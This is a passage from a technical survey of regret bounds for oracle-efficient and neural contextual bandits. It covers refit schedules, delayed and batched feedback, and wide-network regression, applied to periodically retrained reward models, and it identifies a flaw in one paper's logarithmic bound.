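$$\sqrt K \sum_m n_m \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(n_{m-1})}{n_{m-1}}} \;=\; 2\sqrt K \sum_m \sqrt{n_{m-1}\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(n_{m-1})} \;\le\; 2\sqrt{K\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)}\,\sum_m \sqrt{n_{m-1}} .$$

The terms $\sqrt{n_{m-1}}$ form a geometric series whose sum is at most a constant times $\sqrt T$. The regret is therefore of order

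$$\sqrt{KT\cdot \mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)},$$

up to the $\log(1/\delta)$ terms. This is SquareCB's rate, but the deployed model changes only about $\log_2 T$ times. An online learner with regression regret of order $\sqrt T$ again gives regret of order $\sqrt K\,T^{3/4}$.

Unlike SquareCB, the epoch version requires independent contexts, but its gradient pass has to do well only on independent examples. Its constants are also worse. With four responses, 1,000 functions and 200,000 labels, its bound is more than 1 per round, while SquareCB's is about 0.14.

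The learner can continue training across epochs instead of returning to its initial weights at each one. If its regret bound holds over the whole run, including the changes of exploration rule, then the average of the latest epoch's predictors has excess risk of at most about $\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(\tau_m)/n_m$, because that epoch's share of the squared error can't exceed the total. Since the latest epoch contains about half of all labels, this usually loosens the bound by no more than a factor of two.

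The regret bound for one pass over the labels doesn't extend to a refit that goes through the data several times. After the first pass, the learner has already trained on every example, so its errors on those examples no longer estimate its errors on new ones.

### Learning online from a sequence of refits

Foster and colleagues study the opposite conversion. They ask whether a learner can predict well online if it has access only to offline fits. Each round of their protocol has three steps:

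1. The offline oracle fits the data so far and returns a function $\hat f^{\,t}$ whose total squared error on the past inputs is at most $\beta$, the quantity written $\beta_{\mathrm{Off}}$ earlier.
2. The learner chooses how to predict, using the past inputs and all the fits up to now.
3. Nature picks the next input in any way it likes. The outcome goes to the oracle, but the learner never sees it.

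The third step hides the labels from the learner, although a real developer has them, to isolate how much information the fits themselves carry. A learner with access to the labels could ignore the fits and run exponential weights, so its performance need not depend on the fits.

The paper's solution is version space averaging. The learner keeps every function that agrees well enough with all the fits so far:

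$$\mathcal F_t = \Big\{ f\in\mathcal F : \sum_{\tau<s}\big(\hat f^{\,s}(z_\tau)-f(z_\tau)\big)^2 \le \beta \ \text{ for every } s\le t \Big\}.$$

The oracle guarantees that the true function always belongs to this set. The learner predicts with the average of the functions in $\mathcal F_t$, or with a random one if predictions must be yes or no.

The error bound follows from counting how much damage each false function can do. A function in $\mathcal F_t$ is close to the latest fit on past inputs, and that fit is close to the truth there. Since $(a+b)^2 \le 2a^2+2b^2$, the function's own squared errors on past inputs add up to at most $4\beta$. One more round can add at most 1 before the function drops out. Its error also counts only in proportion to its share of the average, which is $1/|\mathcal F_t|$ in round $t$ and grows as the set shrinks. The functions that drop out after round $t$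 therefore contribute at most $(4\beta+1)(|\mathcal F_t|-|\mathcal F_{t+1}|)/|\mathcal F_t|$ in total. Adding this up over all rounds gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^T \big(\bar f_t(z_t)-f^*(z_t)\big)^2 \;\le\; (4\beta+1)\log|\mathcal F|,$$

where $\bar f_t$ is the average in round $t$. The order of the bound is $(\beta+1)\log|\mathcal F|$, and it holds for any sequence of inputs.

So a sequence of refits contains enough information for online prediction. For least squares, $\beta$ is of order $\log|\mathcal F|$, so the online error is of order $(\log|\mathcal F|)^2$, compared with $\log|\mathcal F|$ for exponential weights. With 1,000 functions, rewards between 0 and 1, and $\delta=0.05$, $\beta$ is about 20 and the bound is about 550, compared with 13.8 for exponential weights. If SquareCB used this learner as its oracle for 200,000 rounds with four responses, its regret bound would be about 0.49 per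 round, compared with 0.14 using exponential weights.

Foster and colleagues prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable, using a class that contains all $2^N$ ways of labelling $N$ inputs with 0 or 1. Their oracle reports 0 for an input until that input has appeared about $\beta$ times, then reveals the true label. Nature shows each input about $\beta$ times in a row before the next. The oracle meets its guarantee, yet the learner has to guess throughout each block. With 10 inputs and $\beta=20$, it makes about 100 errors on average, whereas a learner that saw the labels would make about 5, because one appearance would reveal each answer. In general the error is of order $(\beta+1)N$, which matches the upper bound up to constants because $\log|\mathcal F|$ is proportional to $N$.

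### The computational cost

Version space averaging has to check every function in the class, so it is no more practical for a neural network than exponential weights. Foster and colleagues show that if one-way functions exist, as modern cryptography assumes, no polynomial-time method can work for every class. For some classes of easily computed functions, with oracles that fit all past data perfectly, every polynomial-time learner in this protocol has expected error of at least $T/4$. This holds for any polynomial number of rounds. A learner with unlimited computation would make only about $\sqrt n$ errors, where $n$ is the number of bits in an input. The oracles in this proof can return functions outside the class, and the paper leaves open whether the result holds if they can't.

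The paper also has a positive result for learners that predict a distribution over outcomes, as reward models do when they predict the probability of a choice. If a fast online learner exists for the raw data, a fast one exists that uses only the fits. The result relies on later refits having trained on earlier inputs. For each input, the method averages the next $N$ fits, and the squared errors of these averages add up to at most about $N+\beta T/N$. It then samples made-up outcomes from the averaged fits and trains the online learner on them, with a delay of $N$ rounds.

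This result is less useful to a developer than it sounds, because it requires a fast online learner. A developer who had one could train it on the real labels.

In another line of research, the learner sees the labels but doesn't know the function class, and it can learn about the class only by asking an oracle to fit datasets. The usual measure of difficulty for yes-or-no predictions is the Littlestone dimension $d$, the number of mistakes the best possible learner makes in the worst case when some function in the class fits all the labels. *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls* (Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami, 2025) proves that a learner that can only request fits makes at least on the order of $2^d$ mistakes, however many it requests. For $d=10$, that is about 1,000 mistakes instead of 10.

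The number of fits also matters when no function in the class explains the labels. Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami (2026), in *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning*, show that a learner limited to $Q$ fits has regret of at least order $T/Q$ when $Q$ is much smaller than $\sqrt T$, even for classes with $d=1$. A fixed number of refits therefore means regret proportional to $T$. This lower bound doesn't carry over to FALCON, which assumes independent contexts and realizability, although FALCON's 17 refits in 200,000 rounds are far fewer than $\sqrt T$, which is about 450. The same paper gives an algorithm that achieves regret of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, with up to about $T^{v+1}$ oracle calls, where $v$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. With $v=10$ and $T=200{,}000$, that is about $10^{58}$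 calls.

### Keeping only the latest refit

Version space averaging uses every past fit and every past input. A deployed reward model is normally just the latest refit, and SquareCB likewise consults only its oracle's current predictions. As mentioned earlier, a learner restricted to the latest refit can have error of order $N$ on a class of $N$ functions. When the fits are imperfect, Foster and colleagues show that the error can grow to order

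$$(\beta+1)\min(|\mathcal X|,|\mathcal F|),$$

where $|\mathcal X|$ is the number of possible inputs.

To see why, take 1,024 prompts and 1,024 functions, where function $i$ gives 1 to prompt $i$ and 0 to all the others. One of these functions is the truth, so exactly one prompt has the value 1. Suppose the oracle always returns a function that is right on every prompt it has seen, so $\beta=0$, and gives 1 to every prompt it hasn't. If the prompts arrive one at a time and the prompt whose value is 1 comes last, a learner that deploys each refit unchanged is wrong on the first 1,023.

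The halving algorithm does far better. It predicts by majority vote among the functions that agree with everything seen so far, so each mistake eliminates at least half of them. Since $1{,}024=2^{10}$, it makes at most 10 mistakes on any class of this size, though on this class it makes at most one.

If a learner tried to correct the refits, for instance by predicting 0 wherever the refit gives 1, an adversary could show the special prompt repeatedly, and the learner would overrule a correct refit each time. The refit gives the same value to a prompt it has learned about and to prompts it has never seen, so the learner can't tell them apart. A record of past prompts would let it do so. Storing all the old refits without the prompts wouldn't, and the lower bound still holds in that case. When $\beta$ is positive, the oracle can take longer to correct each mistake, which gives the factor $\beta+1$.

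Most developers do keep their training prompts, so the missing information isn't their main obstacle. The harder part is the computation.

### Why FALCON can still use the latest refit

FALCON acts only on the latest refit and still has regret of order $\sqrt T$. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, because FALCON's oracle has to be accurate on new draws as well as past data. After 500 uniformly random prompts, the oracle in the example would still be wrong on about 61% of all prompts. Least squares over the same class has excess risk of at most 0.002, because it returns one of the 1,024 functions and any two of those differ on only two prompts. An adversary could pick one of those two prompts every time, but FALCON assumes that prompts arrive independently.

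The actions still depend on earlier predictions, but Foster and colleagues show that this does limited harm when contexts are independent. Suppose each fit has a total error of at most $\beta$ over the exploration rules used so far, averaging over contexts. Using every fit unchanged then gives an online error of order $\sqrt{KT\beta\log T}+K$. Substituting this into SquareCB's bound gives regret of order $(KT)^{3/4}\beta^{1/4}$, up to logarithmic factors. (The paper prints $K^{1/4}$, but the substitution gives $K^{3/4}$.) This is sublinear in $T$, though worse than FALCON's $\sqrt{KT\beta}$.

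A sharper bound on the online error wouldn't close this gap, because the error can be of order $\sqrt{T\beta}$. The example that proves this has two actions and many equally likely contexts, and every reward is zero. At any time the fit overrates one action in one context, and the exploration rule takes that action there. By the time the oracle has to correct the mistake, it has switched to overrating an action in another context. Prediction errors keep accumulating, but regret is zero because all actions are equally good. So low online error is sufficient for low regret but not necessary, and FALCON's proof compares policies across epochs without bounding online error.

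### Between independent and arbitrary contexts

Real prompts fall somewhere between independent draws from a fixed distribution and the choices of an adversary. Block, Dagan and colleagues analyze a middle case in *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (2022). In every round an adversary chooses a distribution, which can depend on everything so far, and the context is drawn from it. The only restriction is that no context may be more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely as under a fixed base distribution. At $\sigma=1$ the contexts are independent draws from the base distribution, and as $\sigma$ approaches 0 the adversary can do almost anything. Unlike the drift condition that Qin and Zhang use for OE2D, this restriction allows a context's probability to fall to zero.

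With unlimited computation, regret is larger than with independent data only by factors logarithmic in $T/\sigma$. The dependence on $\sigma$ is much worse for algorithms that rely on an offline oracle. One of Block and colleagues' algorithms has regret that grows like $\sigma^{-1/2}$. They also prove that any algorithm that commits to a function from the class before seeing the context needs computation time of order at least $\sigma^{-1/2}$, up to logarithmic factors. For bandits, they show that an oracle-based algorithm can make average regret go to zero whenever the class is learnable from independent data.

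The difference is large if we treat a language model's responses as part of the context. The earlier 200-token response became about 17,000 times more likely after an update, so $\sigma$ is at most 1/17,000 relative to the old language model. At $\sigma = 1/17{,}000$ and over 200,000 rounds, $\log(T/\sigma)$ is about 22, compared with 12 for independent data, but $\sigma^{-1/2}$ is about 130.

A better base distribution can help. If prompts come from 18 distributions during a run, an equal mixture of all 18 has $\sigma$ of at least 1/18, however different they are. But the algorithms have to sample from the base distribution, and a developer can't yet sample the prompts that will arrive later in the run.

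A different compromise keeps the contexts independent and lets the losses vary. Banihashem and Hajiaghayi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for Oracle-Efficient Adversarial Contextual Bandits*, allow a new loss function in every round, as long as the whole sequence is fixed before learning starts. This could describe raters whose standards drift for reasons unrelated to the learner, which SquareCB's theorem excludes. For $N$ policies, the expected regret against the best one is of order

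$$\sqrt{KT\log(2N)}\,\log(2KT).$$

Earlier oracle-based algorithms for this problem, including the one by Buzaglo and Hazan, had bounds of order $T^{3/4}$ and later $T^{2/3}$. The new algorithm samples extra contexts and adds random noise to each policy's score on them. It sets the amount of noise for each context and action by solving a convex optimization problem. The better rate matters only for very long runs. If we ignore the unspecified constants, with four actions and 1,000 policies the new bound is smaller than the best earlier one only after several billion rounds.

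The result also doesn't carry over directly to reward models, because its oracle finds the lowest total cost that any policy in the class achieves on a list of contexts and costs. Fitting a reward model by regression doesn't by itself provide that minimum, even if the network's squared error is small.

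## Updating in batches and learning from late labels

SquareCB updates its oracle after every label, whereas a developer who retrains periodically uses most labels late. If the model stays frozen for blocks of $B$ rounds, the delay before a label affects a prediction is longest for the first round of a block, at $d_{\max} = B-1$ rounds, and zero for the last. The delays over a run of $T$ rounds add up to $D = T(B-1)/2$, which is 6.3 million for 200,000 rounds in blocks of 64.

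A model that updates late is still an online predictor, so SquareCB's theorem still applies to it. But its regression regret is larger, by an amount that depends on the oracle and the order in which prompts arrive.

### A delay of one round

Levy, Cohen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Regret Bounds for Adversarial Contextual Bandits with General Function Approximation* that a one-round delay can make a perfect oracle useless. Their Theorem 4.3 uses two actions and $T$ contexts, which arrive once each in a fixed order. In each context, a fair coin decides which action has loss 0 and which has loss 1. The function class contains the true function $f^*$ and $T$ others. Function $f_i$ agrees with $f^*$ on context $i$ and takes random values on all other contexts.

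The oracle returns $f_t$ for round $t$. Without delay, its prediction is right every time, so its regression regret is zero. With a delay of one round, the learner has seen only $f_1,\dots,f_{t-1}$ when it acts in round $t$. The values of these functions on context $t$ are coin flips unrelated to the truth, so any learner picks the wrong action half the time and has expected regret $T/2$.

The theorem covers every algorithm that accesses the class only through the oracle. A learner that could inspect the class directly would do far better, because each label rules out about half of the remaining false functions. If there were 200,000 false functions, about 18 labels would rule out nearly all of them.

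The oracle's zero regret also depends on the order of the contexts. In a different order, its predictions would be no better than chance. No oracle could have zero regret on every order, since coin flips decide the losses. So the theorem doesn't settle what an oracle with a guarantee for every sequence can do when labels are late. But it does show that we can't rely on low error in one particular run, because error that is low with immediate updates may not stay low when the same model learns one round later.

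A reward network could have a milder version of this problem. If many prompts about one news story arrive together, a network updated after every label may predict the next choice well only because it has just trained on a similar one. If the network were updated every 64 labels instead, it would lose that advantage for up to 64 prompts whenever the story changed.

### Oracles that change slowly

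To get a bound, Levy and colleagues assume that the oracle's predictions change slowly. Let $\hat f_t$ be the function that the oracle would use in round $t$ if there were no delay. They require

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \sup_{x,a}\big(\hat f_t(x,a) - \hat f_{t+1}(x,a)\big)^2\Big] \le \beta .$$

The proof also requires labels to arrive in the order of their rounds, possibly several at a time. It compares the oracle's functions with the ones it would have produced without delay, and these could differ if labels arrived out of order. Periodic retraining satisfies this assumption because all the labels in a block become available together.

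When labels arrive, the algorithm feeds them to the oracle one by one, keeps only the last function, and explores with a version of inverse gap weighting. Levy and colleagues prove that its expected regret is at most

$$d_{\max} + 4\sqrt{KT\cdot\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)} + 2\sqrt{d_{\max}\,D\,\beta}.$$

The middle term is SquareCB's bound without delay. The last term comes from acting on an outdated function, which differs from the current one by at most the sum of the changes made since. Each change counts once for every label still outstanding, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the sum of changes using the sum of their squares, which $\beta$ limits. For blocks of $B$ rounds, the last term is $\sqrt2\,(B-1)\sqrt{\beta T}$.

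For a finite class, a version of exponential weights with a small learning rate has $\beta \le 2\log|\mathcal{F}|$ and regression regret of at most $36\log|\mathcal{F}|$. With 1,000 functions, four responses and blocks of 64, the bound is slightly more than 1 per round after 200,000 rounds, which is too large to guarantee anything. About 0.74 of that comes from the delay. The bound falls to 0.10 after 20 million rounds.

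A reward network trained with a constant step size probably wouldn't satisfy the stability assumption with a useful $\beta$. If each label changes the prediction for some response by 0.01, then $\beta$ is at least $0.0001\,T$, and with blocks of 64 the delay term is about 0.89 per round, however long the run is. For the delay term per round to fall with longer runs, the changes have to shrink as training continues.

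Levy and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order $\sqrt{KT\log|\mathcal{F}|} + \sqrt{D\log|\mathcal{F}|}$, which is smaller than their upper bound by a factor of $\sqrt{d_{\max}}$ in the delay term. They think the upper bound is the one that can be improved. The proof of the lower bound uses blocks whose labels all arrive at the end, as in periodic retraining, but it repeats the same loss throughout each block. Labels with independent noise would give the learner more information.

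### Batch-mode oracles and the factor of B

Another approach is to include the batches in the definition of the oracle. Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal and Efficient Contextual Combinatorial Semi-bandits with General Function Approximation*, do this for a learner that picks several actions at once, such as the items on a web page, and observes a reward for each. The oracle commits to a function $\hat f_j$ before batch $j$, then receives up to $B$ labeled examples $(z_{j,b}, y_{j,b})$. Its regression regret is

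$$\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{batch}} = \sum_{j}\sum_{b}\big(\hat f_j(z_{j,b}) - y_{j,b}\big)^2 - \min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\sum_j\sum_b \big(f(z_{j,b}) - y_{j,b}\big)^2 .$$

For a finite class, Qin and Zhang assume that this is of order $B\log|\mathcal{F}|$. Their algorithm then has regret of order $\sqrt{mKT\log|\mathcal{F}|}$ up to logarithmic factors, where $K$ is the number of available actions and $m$ is the most it can pick in a round. They prove a matching lower bound.

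A batch in their problem is several labels for one context, whereas in periodic retraining it is $B$ separate prompts, each with its own label. The definition of $\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{batch}}$ covers both because it does not restrict how the examples in a batch are related.

The factor of $B$ comes from a conversion that Qin and Zhang attribute to Mesterharm's *On-Line Learning with Delayed Label Feedback* (2005). *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) traces the idea to earlier work by Weinberger and Ordentlich and gives a short general proof. For batches of 64, the conversion runs 64 separate copies of the online oracle. The first copy predicts for the first prompt of every batch, the second copy for the second prompt, and so on. Each copy receives its label before its next prediction, so no copy has delayed feedback.

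Each copy predicts for $T/B$ prompts, so its excess error over the best function for those prompts is at most $\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T/B)$. The best single function for the whole run can't do better on any copy's prompts than the best function chosen for them alone. Adding up the copies gives

$$\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{batch}} \le B\cdot\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T/B) \le B\cdot\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T).$$

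With $B = 64$, regression regret therefore grows at most 64-fold. SquareCB's main term is proportional to the square root of regression regret, so it grows at most 8-fold. With four responses, 1,000 functions and 200,000 rounds, the bound on regression regret rises from 13.8 to 884, and SquareCB's full bound rises from 0.14 to 0.60 per round. The per-round bound would take about 4 million rounds to return to 0.14. The increase is smaller if regression regret grows with $T$. For example, if regression regret is of order $\sqrt T$, batching changes it to $\sqrt{BT}$, which is 8 times larger, and SquareCB's main term grows by a factor of 2.8.

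Some oracles need only one copy that learns more slowly, rather than 64 copies trained on 3,125 labels each, which would be impractical for a large reward network. Exponential weights keeps the bound of $2B\log|\mathcal{F}|$ if it divides its learning rate by $B$, because the usual proof then applies to the average loss of each batch. For convex losses, *Universal Online Convex Optimization With Delayed Feedback* (Qiu, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) gives a single gradient-based algorithm whose regret is roughly of order $\sqrt{T+D}$, which for blocks of 64 is 5.7 times $\sqrt{T}$, the order without delay. If the losses are also strongly convex, the regret is at most of order $B\log T$, up to a very slowly growing factor. The gradient results require convexity, so they don't cover taking one gradient step per batch on a reward network.

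The factor of $B$ is unavoidable in the worst case, in which every example repeats until its first label arrives. Delay increases regret much less when the data is independent. Joulani and colleagues find that delay multiplies regret in adversarial problems but only adds to it in stochastic ones. For independent contexts and a finite set of policies $\Pi$, Levy and colleagues cite a regret bound of order $\sqrt{K\log|\Pi|}\,(d+\sqrt T)$ for a constant delay $d$, up to logarithmic factors. At $d = 63$ and $T = 200{,}000$, the delay increases that bound by about 14%.

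A batch of varied prompts probably resembles the independent case more than the worst case. But one language model writes all the responses, so a style that the reward model overrates can appear in all 64 comparisons before the first correction.

### Batched Neural Bandits

The results so far take the oracle as given, but *Batched Neural Bandits* (Gu, Karbasi and colleagues, 2021) analyzes a neural network trained by gradient descent and examines how rarely it can be retrained. The algorithm, BatchNeuralUCB, predicts each action's reward, adds a bonus for inputs unlike those it has trained on, and takes the action with the highest total. At each retraining, it resets the network to its initial weights and trains it on all the data so far.

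With $M$ equally spaced retrainings, regret is of order

$$\tilde d\sqrt T + \frac{\tilde d\,T}{M},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The effective dimension $\tilde d$ is roughly the number of independent ways in which a very wide network's predictions can vary over the inputs in the run. The second term is $\tilde d$ times the length of a block.

The proof uses the determinant of a matrix built from the network's gradients on past inputs. This determinant grows quickly when new inputs are unlike old ones. If it at most doubles during a block, outdated bonuses increase the regret bound by a factor of at most $\sqrt2$. The determinant can more than double during at most about $\tilde d\log T$ blocks, and the proof assumes the maximum regret for every round in those blocks.

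About $\sqrt T$ retrainings are therefore enough to match the order of the bound for retraining after every round. For 200,000 rounds, this is about 447 retrainings, one every 447 rounds. Gu and colleagues cite a lower bound for linear rewards showing that a fixed schedule needs at least on the order of $\sqrt T$ retrainings.

An adaptive schedule retrains whenever the determinant has grown by a chosen factor, which takes about $\tilde d\log T$ retrainings. This saves many retrainings in long runs, but in short runs a large $\tilde d$ can cancel the saving. With four actions and 200,000 rounds, and ignoring constants, the adaptive schedule needs fewer retrainings than the fixed one only if $\tilde d$ is below about 33.

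These counts hold even when contexts are not independent. *Practical and Optimal Algorithm for Linear Contextual Bandits with Rare Parameter Updates* (2026) reports that when contexts are independent and rewards are linear, fixed schedules achieve optimal regret with only about $\log\log T$ updates. FALCON needs the same order of updates when $T$ is known.

Gu and colleagues tested the algorithm on runs of 2,000 rounds, repeated ten times. On synthetic data with four actions, regret stayed within a factor of two of the fully sequential version in every configuration except the fixed schedule with 40 batches. The algorithm made about a tenth as many updates and took about a tenth of the time. On a dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms, adaptive schedules with 250 batches had about 20% more regret than the sequential version and ran eight times faster. An adaptive schedule with 40 batches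 did better than a fixed one with 250.

The experiments support choosing when to retrain based on how much the data has changed. They are weaker evidence for the regret bound, because the networks had only 100 or 200 hidden units and the exploration bonus used a constant coefficient of 0.001 instead of the theorem's formula.

### What later neural-bandit work changed

The bound also depends on $T$ through $\tilde d$, which can grow with $T$. *Provably and Practically Efficient Neural Contextual Bandits* (Salgia, Vakili and Zhao, 2022) considers the information gain $\Gamma$, which equals the effective dimension up to logarithmic factors. For networks with the common ReLU activation and inputs of $d$ coordinates, the best known upper bound on $\Gamma$ grows like $T^{(d-1)/d}$. With ten coordinates, BatchNeuralUCB's bound then grows like $T^{1.4}$, so the result that $\sqrt T$ retrainings preserve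 it has no value, because the trivial bound of $T$ is better.

Their algorithm, NeuralGCB, sorts past data into about $\log T$ groups by how uncertain the predictions were. It trains a separate network on each group and retrains it only after the group has gained a set number of new examples. If the largest of these numbers is $B$, regret is of order

$$\sqrt{T\,\Gamma} + B\,\Gamma$$

up to logarithmic factors. For ReLU networks with ten coordinates, the first term grows like $T^{0.95}$, so the bound is finally sublinear, though barely. Smoother activations bring the exponent closer to $1/2$. The batch term stays below the first term if $B^2\Gamma \le T$. With batches of 64 and 200,000 rounds, that requires $\Gamma$ to be at most 49.

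In experiments with 2,000 rounds, the batched versions ran much faster than the sequential ones and had comparable regret. NeuralGCB had less regret than BatchNeuralUCB for similar running times.

*Neural Contextual Bandits Under Delayed Feedback Constraints* (Moghimi, Jose and Moothedath, 2025) studies labels that arrive after independent random delays. The network retrains every round on the labels that have arrived so far. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret bound is of order $\tilde d\sqrt T$ plus $\tilde d^{3/2}$ times a quantity close to the average delay. The delay again adds to regret instead of multiplying it, but the bound has the same weakness when $\tilde d$ grows.

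All three neural analyses require networks so wide that training barely moves the weights from their initial values. The required width grows as a power of $T$, and no developer chooses a reward model's width that way. Developers pick retraining schedules for convenience. For example, *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2025) retrains its network for 50 gradient steps every 20 rounds in all its experiments.

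### How long a model can stay frozen

The table compares the bounds for blocks of $B$ rounds, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The last column gives the condition on the delay or batch term, assuming the rest of the bound is sublinear.

| Method | Regret bound | $B$ must grow more slowly than |
|---|---|---|
| Stable oracle of Levy and colleagues | $\sqrt{KT\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\mathrm{Sq}}(T)} + B\sqrt{\beta T}$ | $\sqrt{T/\beta}$ |
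| SquareCB with a batch-mode oracle, finite class | $\sqrt{BKT\log\lvert\mathcal{F}\rvert}$ | $T/(K\log\lvert\mathcal{F}\rvert)$ |
| BatchNeuralUCB, equal blocks | $\tilde d\sqrt T + \tilde d B$ | $T/\tilde d$ |
| NeuralGCB | $\sqrt{T\,\Gamma} + B\,\Gamma$ | $T/\Gamma$ |

With a good enough oracle, the blocks in which the model stays frozen can grow with the run, provided that each is a shrinking fraction of it. No method can avoid this condition if prompts can arrive in any order. As in the earlier switch from cooking to law, a new kind of prompt can fill a whole block before the model receives any label for it. If a coin flip decides which of two responses is worth 1 and which is worth 0, the expected regret over that block is $B/2$, which grows in proportion to $T$ if $B$ is a fixed fraction of $T$.

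The limits are much tighter for runs of realistic length. With four responses, 1,000 functions and 200,000 labels, SquareCB's bound with a batch-mode oracle falls below 1 per round only if blocks are shorter than about 196 labels. If the model is refitted every 25,600 labels, the online bound guarantees nothing until the run reaches about 23 million labels. On FALCON's doubling schedule, the last block can contain half of all rounds, so the online bound never becomes useful and the regret guarantee has to rely on the assumption that contexts are independent.

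## Gradient updates with a proved online guarantee

Most online bounds for gradient steps so far have needed a convex loss, and a neural network's loss isn't convex in its weights. *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression* deals with this by training networks so wide that they are almost linear functions of their weights. For such networks, a regression regret of order $\sqrt T$ holds under strong conditions, but the paper's main result, a bound of order $\log T$, can't be correct in the generality it claims. *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) trains only a single linear layer on top of a frozen language model, and its update does meet an online guarantee.

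### Why width helps

Take a fully connected network $f(\theta;x)$ with $m$ units in each hidden layer and random initial weights $\theta_0$. Near those weights,

$$f(\theta;x) \approx f(\theta_0;x) + \langle \nabla f(\theta_0;x),\, \theta-\theta_0\rangle .$$

The network's second derivatives are at most of order $1/\sqrt m$, so the linear approximation improves with width. If it were exact, the squared loss would be convex in $\theta$. At finite width the loss is almost convex, meaning that it falls below its tangent planes by at most an error $\epsilon$ that shrinks like $1/\sqrt m$.

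Projected online gradient descent takes one gradient step per label and pulls the weights back whenever they leave a ball around $\theta_0$. If the ball has radius $R$ and no gradient is longer than $G$, the usual proof bounds the regression regret by about

$$RG\sqrt T + \epsilon T .$$

Chen, Minasyan, Lee and Hazan extended this proof to almost convex losses in 2021. For a ball of fixed radius and a wide enough network, the regression regret is of order $\sqrt T$, as for linear functions, so SquareCB has the same $T^{3/4}$ rate. This regression regret is measured against the best network in the ball, which may still model human preferences poorly if the ball is small.

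### The curvature condition

To improve $\sqrt T$ to $\log T$, *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression* uses a condition called quadratic growth. Let $\ell_t(\theta)$ be the loss on label $t$ and $\theta_t^*$ the closest weights to $\theta$ that minimize it. Quadratic growth requires

$$\ell_t(\theta) - \ell_t(\theta_t^*) \ge \frac{\mu}{2}\,\|\theta-\theta_t^*\|^2 .$$

The proof also requires each $\ell_t$ to have only one minimizer, and it uses a step size of $4/(\mu t)$. Let $A$ be the learner's total loss and $C$ the total loss of some fixed network in the ball with weights $\theta'$. The analysis of the gradient steps gives

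$$A - C \;\le\; \frac{\mu}{8}\sum_t \|\theta_t-\theta'\|^2 + O(\log T) + \epsilon T .$$

If the learner and the fixed network both have a small loss on label $t$, both must be close to $\theta_t^*$ and therefore close to each other. Quadratic growth makes this precise and bounds the first term on the right by $(A+C)/2$. Rearranging gives

$$A \;\le\; 3C + O(\log T) + 2\epsilon T .$$

This regret bound is logarithmic only if some network in the ball has almost no loss. Human choices are too noisy for that unless the network memorizes them. If a response wins 70% of its comparisons, even predicting the true probability gives an expected squared error of $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$ per label. The paper therefore allows the ball to grow until it contains a network that fits every label exactly, which makes $C$ nearly zero.

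### The random perturbation

In an ordinary network, more than one setting of the weights can minimize the loss for a given label. If the prediction is $\theta_1+\theta_2$ and the label is 1, the weights $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ both fit perfectly. The learner and the fixed network can then both have zero loss while their weights are far apart, so the proof fails.

The paper's remedy is to add a small random term to the prediction:

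$$\tilde f(\theta;x) = f(\theta;x) + \frac{c}{m^{1/4}}\sum_j \varepsilon_j\,(\theta_j-\theta_{0,j}),$$

where each $\varepsilon_j$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The extra term averages to zero, so it doesn't change the expected prediction. The algorithm draws about $8\log m$ sets of signs and trains on the average loss over them. The paper argues that this loss has a unique minimizer and satisfies quadratic growth with a constant $\mu$ that doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. It concludes that the regression regret is of order $\log T$, both for squared loss and for a version of the log loss that it calls KL loss.

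The paper builds two bandit algorithms on this predictor. NeuSquareCB uses SquareCB's exploration rule, and its stated regret bound is $\sqrt{KT}$ up to logarithmic factors. NeuFastCB trains on the KL loss and plays each action other than the predicted best one with probability

$$p_a = \frac{\hat y_b}{K\hat y_b + \gamma(\hat y_a-\hat y_b)},$$

where $\hat y_b$ is the lowest predicted loss. This is the reweighted rule that *Efficient First-Order Contextual Bandits* tested against SquareCB. It explores less when the best action seems to have almost no loss. In the earlier example with predicted losses of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 and $\gamma = 100$, it plays the second-best response 1.9% of the time. If all four losses were lower by 0.18, that would fall to 0.2%, whereas SquareCB would play it 7.1% of the time in both cases. NeuFastCB's stated bound is of order $\sqrt{KL^*}+K$ up to logarithmic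 factors, where $L^*$ is the total loss of the best policy.

### Why the logarithmic bound fails

Suppose $T$ inputs are mutually perpendicular, each arrives once, and a fair coin decides beforehand whether each input's value is 0 or 1. This satisfies the paper's conditions on the data, and a wide enough network in the ball fits all $T$ values, so the best network has no loss. But earlier coin flips don't help a learner predict the next one, so the learner's expected squared error is at least 1/4 in every round. Its expected regression regret is therefore at least $T/4$, or 50,000 after 200,000 rounds.

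The bandit bounds fail for the same reason. If every round offers two new inputs, and a fair coin flip determines which has loss 0 and which has loss 1, any algorithm has expected regret $T/2$. But NeuFastCB's bound would limit regret to about $K$, because the best policy has no loss.

The mistake is in the proof that the perturbed loss has a unique minimizer. The proof shows that the loss probably curves upwards in any one fixed direction, but not that it probably does so in all directions at once. The perturbed loss depends on the weights only through the network's output and one random sum for each set of signs. With two hidden layers of 10,000 units, these are only 75 numbers, too few to determine more than 100 million weights. Drawing many more sets of signs could make the minimizer unique, but the curvature would be only of order $1/\sqrt m$ in some directions. As the paper notes, the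 standard logarithmic bound would then contain a factor of $\sqrt m$, which is far larger than $T$ at the widths the paper requires.

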